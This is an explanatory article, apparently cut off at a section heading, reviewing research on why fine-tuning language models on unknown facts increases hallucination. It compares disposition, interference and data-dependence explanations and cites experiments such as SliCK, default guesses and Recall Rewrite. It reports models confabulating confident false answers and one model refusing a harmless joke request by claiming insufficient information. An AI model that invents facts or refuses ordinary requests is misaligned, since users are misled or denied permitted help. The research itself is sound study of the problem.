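# Why training a language model on facts it does not know makes it hallucinate more: the competing explanations

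## Training on unknown facts and the two errors it can produce

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in two main stages. In pre-training, they adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large collection of text. This also stores a great deal of factual knowledge in the weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model further on example questions with target answers, usually so that it answers questions and follows instructions instead of just continuing text.

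The target answers come from human annotators or other language models, so some contain facts that the model did not learn in pre-training. Fine-tuning on these facts has the side effect of making the model hallucinate more, meaning that it produces more fluent but false statements. These include wrong answers to questions it previously answered correctly, even questions unrelated to the new facts. Several research groups have measured this effect since 2024, and they explain it in different ways.

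### Fine-tuning and factual recall

SFT teaches by imitation. For a question *x* with a target answer made of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ, the training procedure computes the cross-entropy loss,

*L* = −∑ₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

and changes the weights a little in the direction that makes *L* smaller. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next target token, so lowering the loss means raising those probabilities.

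Suppose the question is "Where is Paris located?" and the target is "France". A model that already gives "France" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on this example, and training on it changes little. If the question is instead "Where is Benedict located?" and the model gives the target, "Hubbard County", a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9, and the weights have to change a good deal to reduce it. The loss formula does not account for whether the model had any basis for the answer. A model that favors "I don't know" also has a high loss whenever the target is a place name. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) worry in *Stick to What You Know* that the same examples that teach a model how to answer also require it to produce facts, some of which it does not know.

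Most experiments on this topic use closed-book question answering, a task that *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020) named and defined. The model receives a question without any supporting document and must answer from its weights. The questions come from facts with three parts: a subject (Paris), a relation (is located in) and an answer (France). A template for each relation turns these facts into questions, so questions about the same relation differ only in the subject's name.

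Two kinds of layer in the network help produce an answer. One kind, the attention layer, moves information between positions in the text. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) explains factual recall using the text "Michael Jordan plays". One attention layer moves "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". A later one moves whatever the model has retrieved about the man to the last position, where the model produces the next word.

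Feed-forward layers process each position separately and do much of the retrieving. Once the vector at "Jordan" represents Michael Jordan the player, their weights add associated information such as "plays basketball". *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes such a layer as a memory that compares its input with a set of stored patterns and adds the vector attached to each matching pattern to its output.

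Some models separate these roles less clearly than others. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that the Qwen models, which many of the fine-tuning experiments use, store a substantial part of their factual associations in early attention layers.

### Measuring what a model knows

An experiment on unknown facts first needs a way to test which facts a model doesn't know, because nobody can read a list of known facts from its weights. The usual test is SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, the study that founded this line of work.

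The test runs on the model before fine-tuning. At that stage the model does not reliably answer questions on their own, so each prompt gives four solved examples of the same relation before the question (a "few-shot" prompt). The choice of examples affects the answer, so Gekhman and colleagues used ten prompts per question, each with a different random set of four examples. From each prompt they took one greedy answer, generated by picking the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, generated by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. That makes 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. An answer counts as correct if it matches the reference answer exactly.

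| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Share of 81,700 training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | not needed | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | not needed | 25% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 34% |

The correct answer to "What is the capital of Toledo District?" is Punta Gorda. Some of the model's greedy answers were "Punta Gorda" and others were "Belmopan", the capital of Belize, where the district is located, so the fact is MaybeKnown. If all ten greedy answers had been "Belmopan" and just one of the 160 samples had been "Punta Gorda", the fact would have been WeaklyKnown. Without that one sample, it would have been Unknown. A *known fact* is one in any of the upper three categories, and an *unknown fact* is one that the model never produces in 170 attempts.

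Exact matching is a strict test that sometimes rejects a correct answer because it is worded differently. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers by hand and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases, and 4 were correct but more or less specific than the reference. Their fine-tuning results also support the Unknown label, since no model in the single-category runs answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

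The test measures only what a model can produce, so it can miss facts stored in the weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested for storage separately, by giving models the Wikipedia text that leads up to a fact and checking whether they could complete it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in a set of 2,150, but without written-out reasoning they could not recall 25–33%. The recall test was much stricter than SliCK, since a model had to answer four differently worded questions, two of them with subject and answer swapped. SliCK's 170 attempts will catch many facts that a single question would miss, but some "unknown" facts may still be stored ones that none of the prompts elicited.

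### The founding experiment

Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a Google model in the middle of a five-size range, and EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from the Wikidata database. They randomly chose 12 relations, including birthplaces, spouses, capitals and record labels.

Every training set had 6,142 examples. The researchers got this number by taking the size of the smallest SliCK category for each relation and adding these sizes up, so that any one category could fill a whole training set. They then varied the share of unknown facts while holding the size and the mix of relations constant. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the model could not answer a test question from a training example.

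They also decided against made-up facts. An invented person with an invented birthplace represents only a small part of new knowledge in practice, since the subject of a new fact is usually familiar. Giving a real person a false birthplace is no better, because it may overwrite something the model has already learned. Several later experiments use invented names for the control they allow, so the first objection applies to them.

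Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. *Early stopping* is the epoch with the best accuracy on a separate set of development questions, and it fell between epochs 5 and 10. *Convergence* is the end of the 50 epochs, when the model reproduced every training answer, known or unknown.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At early stopping, it had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones, and the unknown examples had barely reduced its accuracy on the test questions. By convergence, they had reduced it a lot, and accuracy was lower when the training set contained more of them.

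The harm comes from fitting the unknown facts, not from having fewer known facts to train on. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by deleting the unknown examples from each training set and training on what remained. At early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference. At convergence, the smaller sets produced better models than the full ones, by a margin that grew with the share of unknown facts in the full set. Models trained on the smaller sets also got only slightly worse between early stopping and convergence, so long training does not explain the harm either.

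The size of the damage is clearest when the model is trained on one category at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at early stopping and then at convergence.

| Training set | HighlyKnown test questions | MaybeKnown test questions | All test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 40.5 → 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown only | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 43.6 → 43.2 |
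| WeaklyKnown only | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 39.2 → 35.4 |
| Unknown only | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 37.5 → 25.8 |
| Natural mix of all four | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 43.5 → 41.8 |

(The figures for all test questions look low because a third of those questions are themselves unknown to the model.)

When the model was trained only on unknown facts, it got worse at the facts it had known best, which it had produced in all ten greedy attempts before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on these facts fell from 95.6% at early stopping to 55.8% at convergence, which is about 980 more wrong answers on the 2,464 test questions that cover them.

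WeaklyKnown facts count as known, but training on them lowered accuracy on the best-known questions by more than 20 points, so training on some known facts is also harmful. Training on the natural mix, about a third of which was unknown, lowered accuracy on the same questions by only 2.5 points. The loss was about 16 times as large when all the training facts were unknown.

Gekhman and colleagues summed up the relation between learning and damage in a linear regression. After every epoch of every run they recorded the test accuracy together with the number of known and unknown training examples that the model had fitted by then, *N*ₖₙ and *N*ᵤₙₖ. With |*D*| for the size of the training set, the best-fitting line is

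accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · *N*ₖₙ/|*D*| − 8.3 · *N*ᵤₙₖ/|*D*|,

and it accounts for 86% of the variance in accuracy. Fitting known facts helps, and fitting unknown facts hurts by about as much.

For a training set that is half known and half unknown, with 3,071 examples of each, the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 = 40.55 if the model has fitted the known half and none of the unknown half. Fitting the unknown half as well lowers the prediction by 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.15, to 36.4, slightly below the 36.9 predicted for a model that has fitted nothing.

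Gekhman and colleagues also measured 43.0 at early stopping and 38.8 at convergence for this training set. Both values are about 2.4 points above the line's predictions. The 4.2-point drop between them is almost exactly what the line predicts, although early stopping only approximates a model that has fitted the known half and not the unknown half.

The line fits less well at the extremes. For a training set of only unknown facts, it predicts a drop of 8.3 points from fitting them all, but the measured drop from early stopping was 11.7. For the natural mix, it predicts a drop of a little under 3 points from the unknown third, but the measured drop was 1.7. A few runs cannot establish the shape of a curve, but these suggest that an unknown fact does more damage when fewer known facts accompany it, which a straight line cannot represent.

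All of these results come from one model. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point to the computation required, since sorting the questions took more than 15 million model runs. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the result on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. The two studies share an author, but a separate group, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), had found the same kind of damage a few months earlier in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They used synthetic biographies and worked mainly with a small Qwen 2.5 model, with checks on Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2.

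### Lost answers and invented answers

"The model hallucinates more" can describe two quite different changes. One is the *loss of known answers*: after fine-tuning, the model gives a wrong answer to a question that it answered correctly before. The other is *confabulation*: the model makes up an answer to a question whose answer it never knew. (Some authors use the second word more narrowly. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* it covers only wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.)

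For example, a model might know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, answer those correctly, and decline the other 40. After one kind of fine-tuning, it gets 10 of the 60 wrong and still declines the 40. After another kind, it still gets all 60 right but invents false answers to 10 of the 40. Both versions make ten false statements where the original made none, but accuracy over the 100 questions falls from 60% to 50% in the first case and stays at 60% in the second. A count of false statements therefore includes both errors without distinguishing them, and accuracy reflects only the lost answers.

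Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy, and they define hallucination as failing a question that the model could answer after pre-training. An invented answer to an unknown question scores zero in their test, as would a refusal, so their results are about the loss of known answers. They acknowledge that the results do not show whether the model has lost a fact from its weights or still stores it but no longer produces it.

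Becker and colleagues found a result that sounds similar when summarized but mostly involves the other error. They took real conversations of the kind developers use to build assistants, split the answers into individual claims, and questioned the base model, Qwen 3 4B, to see which claims it could recall. They then built three training sets in which the model knew all, half or none of the factual claims. Each set used the same prompts and contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. After training, each model wrote biographies of 500 people, and a fact-checking pipeline compared every claim with Wikipedia. The column of unsupported claims below is calculated from the other figures.

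| Known share of training claims | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) | Supported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 2,500 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 6,500 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 5,700 | 39.1% |

The share of claims that are supported falls by about 12 points once unknown claims enter the training data, which can fairly be called more hallucination. But the models trained on unknown claims also stated more true things about these people than the model trained only on known ones. They almost stopped refusing to answer, and most of the claims they added were false, which is the pattern of confabulation.

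These counts cannot rule out that some known answers were lost too. Such a loss could explain the drop in supported claims from the second row to the third, but so could the shorter training answers in the last set, which averaged 12.6 claims compared with 13.8.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) show confabulation more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They sorted trivia questions by how badly the pre-trained Llama 2 7B did on them, then tested two fine-tuned versions of the model. As the questions became less familiar, the version trained to answer unfamiliar questions gave more wrong answers, while the version trained to reply "I don't know" to them gave that reply more often. Both versions were mostly right on familiar questions.

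Evidence from outside fine-tuning also suggests that errors on known and unknown facts differ inside the model. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorted the wrong answers of three models by whether the model could produce the right answer under a plain prompt. They then tried steering, which alters the network's internal activations while it runs and can bring out knowledge only if the model has it. Steering reduced the errors on known facts by as much as 22% and made a difference of less than 8% on the rest.

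### The rival explanations

Three explanations of the damage are in competition, and each fits in a sentence.

- The *disposition account* holds that the model learns a general tendency to answer without consulting what it knows, because SFT rewards an answer on every example; Gekhman and colleagues lean this way, since they found damage even on relations that never occurred in training.
- The *interference account*, which Kaplan and colleagues defend, holds that storing new facts disturbs stored facts about subjects with similar internal representations.
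- The *data-dependence account* holds that the damage depends on how well stored the trained-on facts are and on the mix and order of the examples, as when Dang and colleagues found a small number of unknown facts more harmful if no known fact of the same type accompanied them.

These explanations can all be true at once, but they do not explain the two errors equally well. A tendency to answer regardless of knowledge naturally explains confabulation, because a model that would have declined now produces a name. It explains lost answers less obviously. The PaLM model was already answering the HighlyKnown questions correctly, so a stronger tendency to answer should not have lowered its accuracy on them. For the disposition account to explain the fall from 95.6% to 55.8%, the model must have learned to answer in a way that bypasses the stored fact even when it is available, which is more specific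 than learning to always answer.

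## The model learns to answer whether or not it knows

The disposition account is older than the experiments that test it. Between 2021 and 2023, three researchers argued on general grounds that a model trained to imitate well-informed people will learn to make things up. They were trying to explain confabulation. Gekhman and colleagues later used the same idea to explain the loss of known answers.

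### The argument before the experiments

In *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, Leo Gao (2021) discussed behavior cloning, which means training a model to give the highest possible probability to whatever a human demonstrator did. SFT is one case of it. Gao argued that this training makes a model miscalibrated when the demonstrator has information that the model lacks.

Suppose a model is trained to imitate a demonstrator who tells customers when various shops close, having looked up each closing time beforehand. The model cannot look anything up. When asked about a new shop, it can only estimate that five, six and seven o'clock are equally likely. The demonstrator never said "I'd have to check", so a model that imitates the demonstrator faithfully never says it either. It gives each of the three answers a third of the time, as confidently as if it had looked up the closing time.

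In symbols, let *h* be the hidden information and *x* the reply. The imitator's distribution over replies is

*P*(*x*) = ∑ₕ *P*(*x* | *h*) *P*(*h*).

Drawing a reply from this sum is the same as drawing a value of *h* from the model's own beliefs and then replying as if the model had observed it. Gao stresses that nothing in the reply shows that it rests on a guess.

The argument also applies to pre-training, because people who write about a subject usually know more about it than the model does. Gao expected the problem in GPT-3, which had no SFT. On this version, the model learns to guess during pre-training, and SFT at most strengthens the habit or fails to remove it.

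John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to fine-tuning in a 2023 talk. As The Decoder reported, he described the pre-trained network as containing a graph of facts, and said that fine-tuning teaches the model a function that reads answers off the graph. If the training data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the graph already contains "sci-fi", the model learns to output what it knows. But if the data include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and "Solo" is missing from the graph, the model learns to answer without knowing. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more because their graphs are smaller than ChatGPT's.

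Goldberg (2023) gives the fullest statement of this explanation in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and credits Schulman with the core of it. Goldberg argues that when the model does not know the target answer, training may make it memorise that one question and answer, which he calls "not harmful", though useless for other questions. Training may instead teach the model to make things up in general. Nobody can keep such examples out of the data, because nobody knows exactly which facts a model has stored. Goldberg concludes that truthful answering requires reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each.

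Two commenters on Goldberg's essay objected to its argument. One doubted that it holds when fine-tuning changes all the weights, because training then adds the missing fact to the graph along with the habit of answering. The other cited a figure in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, showing that models hallucinated less after SFT than the base models did. Neither objection settles much, but the second commenter was right that the argument still lacked evidence.

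### Two readings of the account

Put together, the early statements give an argument with four premises:

1. SFT rewards the target answer on every example, whether or not the model has stored the fact.
2. If the fact is missing, the model can lower its loss either by memorising this particular answer or by learning a general way to produce plausible answers without the fact.
3. Training teaches the general way, at least in part, because it lowers the loss on many examples at once.
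4. The model then uses this general way on questions outside the training set.

Premise 4 doesn't specify which questions the model answers without using its stored knowledge. On a weak reading, it does this only when it lacks the fact, so the only change is that it abstains less often. On a strong reading, it also does this when it has the fact, so it makes up answers to questions it could have answered correctly.

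Only the strong reading can explain the founding result. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model answers and *c* the share of those answers that are correct. Accuracy is then *a* × *c*. Separating willingness to answer from knowledge in this way is standard in signal detection theory. Suppose a model knows the answers to 100 questions but declines ten of them out of caution, so its accuracy is 90%. If fine-tuning makes it less cautious, it answers those ten as well and its accuracy rises to 100%. Abstaining less can replace a refusal with a right or wrong answer, but it doesn't change the answers that were already right, so it cannot by itself lower accuracy.

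In Gekhman and colleagues' main experiment, every training target was an answer and the model answered every test question, so *a* stayed at 1. Accuracy on the HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, and all of that drop was in *c*.

If made-up replies are almost never right, the model would have to bypass its knowledge on about 42% of the HighlyKnown questions to produce the fall in accuracy from 95.6% to 55.8%, since 55.8 is 58% of 95.6. The same calculation gives only 31% for the MaybeKnown questions, where accuracy fell from 52.9% to 36.6%. A model that bypassed its knowledge equally often on all questions would lose the same proportion of right answers in both categories.

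Lucky guesses could explain the difference, because they add proportionally more to the lower score, but only if about 23% of them were right. These models got no more than 3.2% of the Unknown questions right. Known facts may have more guessable answers than unknown ones, so the strong reading could still be correct, but it can explain why accuracy fell most on the best-known facts only with an extra assumption.

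### The default guess

Kang and colleagues gave the disposition account its most exact form and tested it directly. They start from the observation that pre-training leaves useful associations between a familiar question and its answer, and leaves few or none for an unfamiliar one. The model can still lower its loss on the unfamiliar questions by giving the same well-chosen distribution of answers to all of them. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess". The term here is *default guess*, and its definition is

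*P*ᵤₙ𝒻(*y*) = argmin over *P*(*y*) of ∑ *L*(*P*(*y*), *s*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, *s*ᵢ is the target answer (or, in reinforcement learning, the reward function) for example *i*, and *L* is the loss. The question *x*ᵢ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the default guess is the best that a model can do while ignoring what the question says. Kang and colleagues' hypothesis is that the model learns this guess from the unfamiliar training examples and falls back on it when it meets an unfamiliar question later.

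In SFT, the default guess with the lowest loss gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the targets of the unfamiliar training examples. Let *f*(*y*) be the share of these examples whose target is *y*. If a model gives the same distribution *P* for every one of these questions, its average loss is −∑ *f*(*y*) ln *P*(*y*), which is smallest when *P* equals *f*.

To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. They counted a question as more unfamiliar the less probability the pre-trained model gave to the correct letter. In one training set, each letter was the answer equally often, among both the familiar and the unfamiliar examples. In the other, the familiar examples were the same, but the answer was B for half of the unfamiliar ones and C for the other half.

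A model that spreads its probability evenly over the four letters has a loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 on each unfamiliar example. In the second training set, it can halve that loss to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 without learning the answer to any question, by giving B and C a probability of ½ each.

Both fine-tuned models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C. Kang and colleagues plotted the results separately for each correct letter, and the second model drifted towards B and C even when the correct answer was A or D. The two training sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have made the models answer differently.

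Their trivia test, on a question set called TriviaQA, also had a third labelling scheme besides the two already described:

| Familiar examples | Unfamiliar examples | Behaviour as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Correct answer | More wrong answers |
| Correct answer | "I don't know" | More "I don't know" |
| Correct answer, or "I don't know" at random | Correct answer, or "I don't know" at random | Responses do not vary with familiarity as they do under the second scheme |

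The third scheme, the control, has as many "I don't know" labels as the second but assigns them without regard to what the model knows. The model trained on it did not learn to refuse only unfamiliar questions. So the number of refusals in the training data matters less than whether they are on questions the model can't answer.

The same logic applies to reinforcement learning, where the reward function determines the default guess. Kang and colleagues gave the model a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The reward for abstaining was −3 in one version and 0 in the other. On a multiple-choice question, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so its average reward is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. This is better than −3 and worse than 0, so the model should guess under the first reward function and abstain under the second. The trained models increasingly did so as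 questions became less familiar.

More generally, a model that is right with probability *p* scores 5*p* − 3 on average by answering. If abstaining scores 0, answering is better only when *p* is above 0.6, but if abstaining scores −3, answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. The second case resembles ordinary SFT on data without refusals, where "I don't know" never matches the target.

Kang and colleagues also applied the idea to long texts, where a second model (the reward model) scores the accuracy of each answer. If the unfamiliar examples in the reward model's training data all have high scores, it learns to give high scores to anything unfamiliar. They therefore trained a "conservative" reward model on text sampled from the same Llama model, which mostly contained errors and received low scores when the topic was unfamiliar. Fine-tuning with this reward model raised the share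 of true statements in biographies to 64%, compared with 53% for a standard reward model and 47% for SFT alone. For plot summaries of books and films, the shares were 80%, 54% and 45%.

This account explains confabulation well, including which false answers a model gives to questions it cannot answer and how to replace them with a refusal, but it does not explain the loss of known answers. In the short-answer tests, all the models except the one trained with randomly placed "I don't know" labels responded differently to familiar and unfamiliar questions and favored the correct answer on the familiar ones, so they were using what they knew. That supports the weak reading and counts against the strong one. If the default guess replaces the correct answer as familiarity falls, accuracy on HighlyKnown facts should fall last. Yet in the original experiment, the model lost a larger proportion of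 its right answers on HighlyKnown facts than on MaybeKnown facts. Kang and colleagues limit their claim to entirely unfamiliar questions and leave partly familiar ones open.

The two experiments also differ in how far they train the model. In the B-and-C test, a default guess cannot bring the loss below ln 2. To get any lower, the model has to memorise which questions have the answer B. Gekhman and colleagues' models lost known answers as they memorised the unknown facts. Goldberg had set memorisation aside as harmless.

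In the founding experiment, the damage appeared late in training. A defender of the disposition account could explain this by saying that the model learns to bypass its knowledge while it memorises. But bypassing its knowledge would be a general rule that lowers the loss on thousands of examples at once. The model should learn such a rule faster than thousands of separate answers, so the damage should have appeared early.

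### Damage to relations that were absent from training

The best evidence for the strong reading comes from Gekhman and colleagues themselves. They tested their fine-tuned models on relations that never occurred in the training data. A model might have trained on birthplaces and capitals, for example, and then have to say who founded a company. They fitted the same kind of line as before and got

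accuracy = 36.2 + 3.2 · *N*ₖₙ/|*D*| − 3.0 · *N*ᵤₙₖ/|*D*|,

which accounts for 95% of the variance. Learning known facts helped on the unseen relations, and learning unknown facts hurt.

A tendency to answer without consulting stored knowledge would carry over from questions about birthplaces to questions about founders, while a memorised list of birthplaces has no obvious bearing on founders. Gekhman and colleagues took the result as a sign that the model had learned to produce answers that its existing knowledge does not support.

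The effect is much smaller than on the trained relations, though, where the coefficient for unknown facts was −8.3. Only about 36% of the harm carries over. When half the training set is unknown, fitting that half lowers the score by about 4.2 points on the trained relations and 1.5 points on the unseen ones. This comparison is rough because the two sets of test questions differ in difficulty. If the model had learned to ignore what it knows, it is not clear why it would do so much less often when the question is about a founder. For the strong reading to hold, the bypass must be partly general and partly tied to the kind of question.

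The result also does not rule out the interference account, because two subjects can have similar internal representations even if the questions about them concern different relations. For example, the model may represent a singer in a question about record labels much like a singer in a question about who performed a song. The experiment did not measure how similar the subjects are across relations, which would be necessary to separate the two explanations.

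### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

If rewarding an answer on every example causes the damage, rewarding "I don't know" on the unknown examples should prevent it. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the training set that was half known and half unknown, changing every target in the unknown half to "I don't know".

With the original targets, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at convergence. With the new targets, accuracy on only the questions the model answered was 61.8% at both points.

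The increase from 43.0% to 61.8% is weak evidence by itself, because a model can raise its accuracy on answered questions just by declining the hard ones. The lack of any decline between early stopping and convergence is more informative. It seems at first to confirm the disposition account, because the damage disappears when the model no longer learns to answer regardless of what it knows.

But with the new labels, the model also learns a single reply to all 3,071 questions about unfamiliar subjects instead of memorising their answers. The interference account attributes the damage to storing new facts, which the model no longer has to do. Both accounts predict the benefit, so the experiment is not evidence for one over the other.

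The steady 61.8% accuracy on answered questions shows that wrong answers did not become more common relative to right ones, but the model may still have lost knowledge. If it loses a known fact during training and then responds "I don't know" when asked about it, that question no longer counts as answered, so accuracy can stay the same.

A better test would still require the model to answer and would change only what it has to store. Kaplan and colleagues later came close to running this test. They found that training on unknown facts about random identifiers causes little forgetting, even though the model has to answer those questions too.

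### Fine-tuning only on what the model knows

Short questions with one-word answers are a long way from the data that developers use to build assistants. Becker and colleagues worked with such data: the opening exchanges of 3,468 conversations written by volunteers. A typical answer makes about 18 separate claims, and the model may know most of them and not the rest. The aim of *knowledge-aligned* SFT is to remove or replace the claims that the model does not know before training on the answer. Becker and colleagues compared four ways to do this:

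- FLAME, an earlier method, replaces the human answer with one that the base model wrote itself, on the assumption that a model writes only what it knows.
- UNIT-cut, also an earlier method, keeps the human answer but deletes claims to which the model gives a low probability.
- Evidence Rewrite starts from the model's own answer, as FLAME does, and removes whatever Wikipedia does not support.
- Recall Rewrite keeps the human answer and quizzes the base model about each factual claim in it. Another model writes five questions per claim, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.

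Recall Rewrite rightly removes some true claims because the base model, Qwen 3 4B, cannot recall them. One human answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. In all ten attempts, the model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's matter and energy combined, so the claim had to be removed. The procedure removed 8,199 of 39,853 factual claims, about a fifth. In 302 cases, too little of the answer remained, and the rewriting model replaced the whole answer with a refusal.

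The table shows how the resulting models did when asked for biographies of 500 people. The last column covers a second test with 500 more varied subjects, and the unsupported-claims column is calculated from the other figures.

| Training data | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) | Supported share | Supported share, varied subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
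| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

The model trained with Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims, largely because it says less. It made about 7,000 fewer unsupported claims than the model trained on the original answers, but also about 2,500 fewer supported ones. The UNIT-cut model refused as rarely as the original-answer model and made almost exactly as many supported claims, but about 2,900 fewer unsupported ones. A model can apparently abstain from a single detail while still answering the question, so the weak reading applies to individual claims as well as to whole answers.

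FLAME's failure fits the disposition account better than the interference account. The base model's own answers should contain less that is new to it than human answers do, so under the interference account, training on them should do less damage. Yet the model trained on them made false claims just as freely. The disposition account can explain this, because the base model's answers include fabrications and training on them rewards fabricating. The evidence doesn't separate the two accounts cleanly, though, because a birth date that the base model sampled from many possible ones still has to be memorised if training repeats it.

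The comparison in the table changes several things at once, because the rewriting added 302 refusals to the Recall Rewrite data only. Becker and colleagues avoid this problem in a controlled experiment that includes the same 302 refusals in every training set. In that experiment, training on unknown claims nearly eliminated refusals on the biographies. On the more varied subjects, refusals fell from 97 to 45 when half of the factual claims were unknown, and to 22 when all of them were.

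Kang and colleagues' third labelling scheme suggests why 302 refusals can have such different effects. When the other training answers contain only known claims, the model is trained to answer roughly what it knows and refuse what it doesn't. When those answers also contain unknown claims, the model is trained to refuse some things it doesn't know and answer others, which weakens the link between refusal and ignorance.

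A separate test, which mixes answerable questions with questions about things that do not exist, fits this explanation. On two of its three parts, the models trained on data in which half or all of the claims were unknown refused no more of the impossible questions than the model trained on the original answers, and a larger share of their refusals were of questions with a real answer. These models had become less selective about which questions they refused, as well as more likely to answer.

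A model can also learn to refuse regardless of what it knows. The Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of these asked for jokes, poems or opinions. When asked for a short joke about a man who works at the tax office, it replied that it had insufficient information. Its training data contained a few such refusals, including one to a request for a funny joke. This supports premise 4, since SFT can teach a way of responding that spreads to questions where it makes no sense, although here the model learned to refuse rather than to answer.

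The results also allow a partial check of the cure Schulman and Goldberg proposed. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, published its weights after each stage of training. Becker and colleagues asked each version to write the same 500 biographies. After SFT, the model refused 9 times, and 30.7% of its claims were supported. After training on preferences between pairs of answers, it refused 200 times, and 45.7% of its claims were supported. After a final stage of reinforcement learning, it refused 229 times, and 51.8% were supported. The number of supported claims rose from 4,638 to 5,230 and then fell to 4,860, still slightly more than after SFT. Later training therefore reversed much of the guessing, as one would expect if guessing is a disposition, although the later stages differed from SFT in their data as well as their method.

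One of these results bears on whether training on unknown claims destroys facts the model knew. If it does, a model spared that training should be able to state more true facts. The Recall Rewrite model stated fewer. On the 248 people about whom both models wrote a biography, it averaged 10.3 true claims and 8.0 false ones, compared with 14.7 true and 15.6 false for the model trained on the original answers. But its answers were also shorter, so it may have left out facts that it still knew.

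Occasionally it looks as if training made a model lose knowledge. When asked about Monocle3, a program for analysing gene activity in individual cells, the Recall Rewrite model described it correctly, while the model trained on the original answers described a device for stimulating the brain. Since both models started from the same weights, the base model presumably had the right association, and ordinary SFT made the model less likely, or unable, to use it. But the Recall Rewrite model made more false claims than the other model on 78 of the 444 varied subjects that both described.

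These models also had little opportunity to lose facts. Becker and colleagues trained for 5 epochs. Gekhman and colleagues trained for 50, and after roughly 5 to 10 epochs their models had memorised few of the unknown facts and lost few of the known ones. Epochs are not strictly comparable across such different models and data, but five passes over long conversational answers probably leave most of the unknown claims unmemorised. That much training is still enough to change when a model answers. The founding experiment's large loss of known answers came only with much longer training, after the model had memorised the new facts one by one.

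## Little-known entities teach the model to ignore the subject of the question

The strong reading of the disposition account does not explain how a model could come to bypass a fact it has stored. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes a mechanism that works even if none of the training facts are new to the model.

A question such as "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" gives a model two clues, the subject (Edwin Wallock) and the relation (occupation). If the model has stored enough about Wallock, his name leads it to "actor". But it can also ignore the name and answer "actor" because many questions about occupations have that answer, which Ghosal and colleagues call a shortcut. When the training questions are about little-known people, the names help little, and the model can lower its loss more by relying on the shortcut.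 It then uses the shortcut for other people, including some whose occupations it has stored.

The shortcut resembles Kang and colleagues' default guess, but it can also displace answers the model has stored. This explanation is the part of the data-dependence account that concerns how well known the entities are.

### A simulation in which no fact is new

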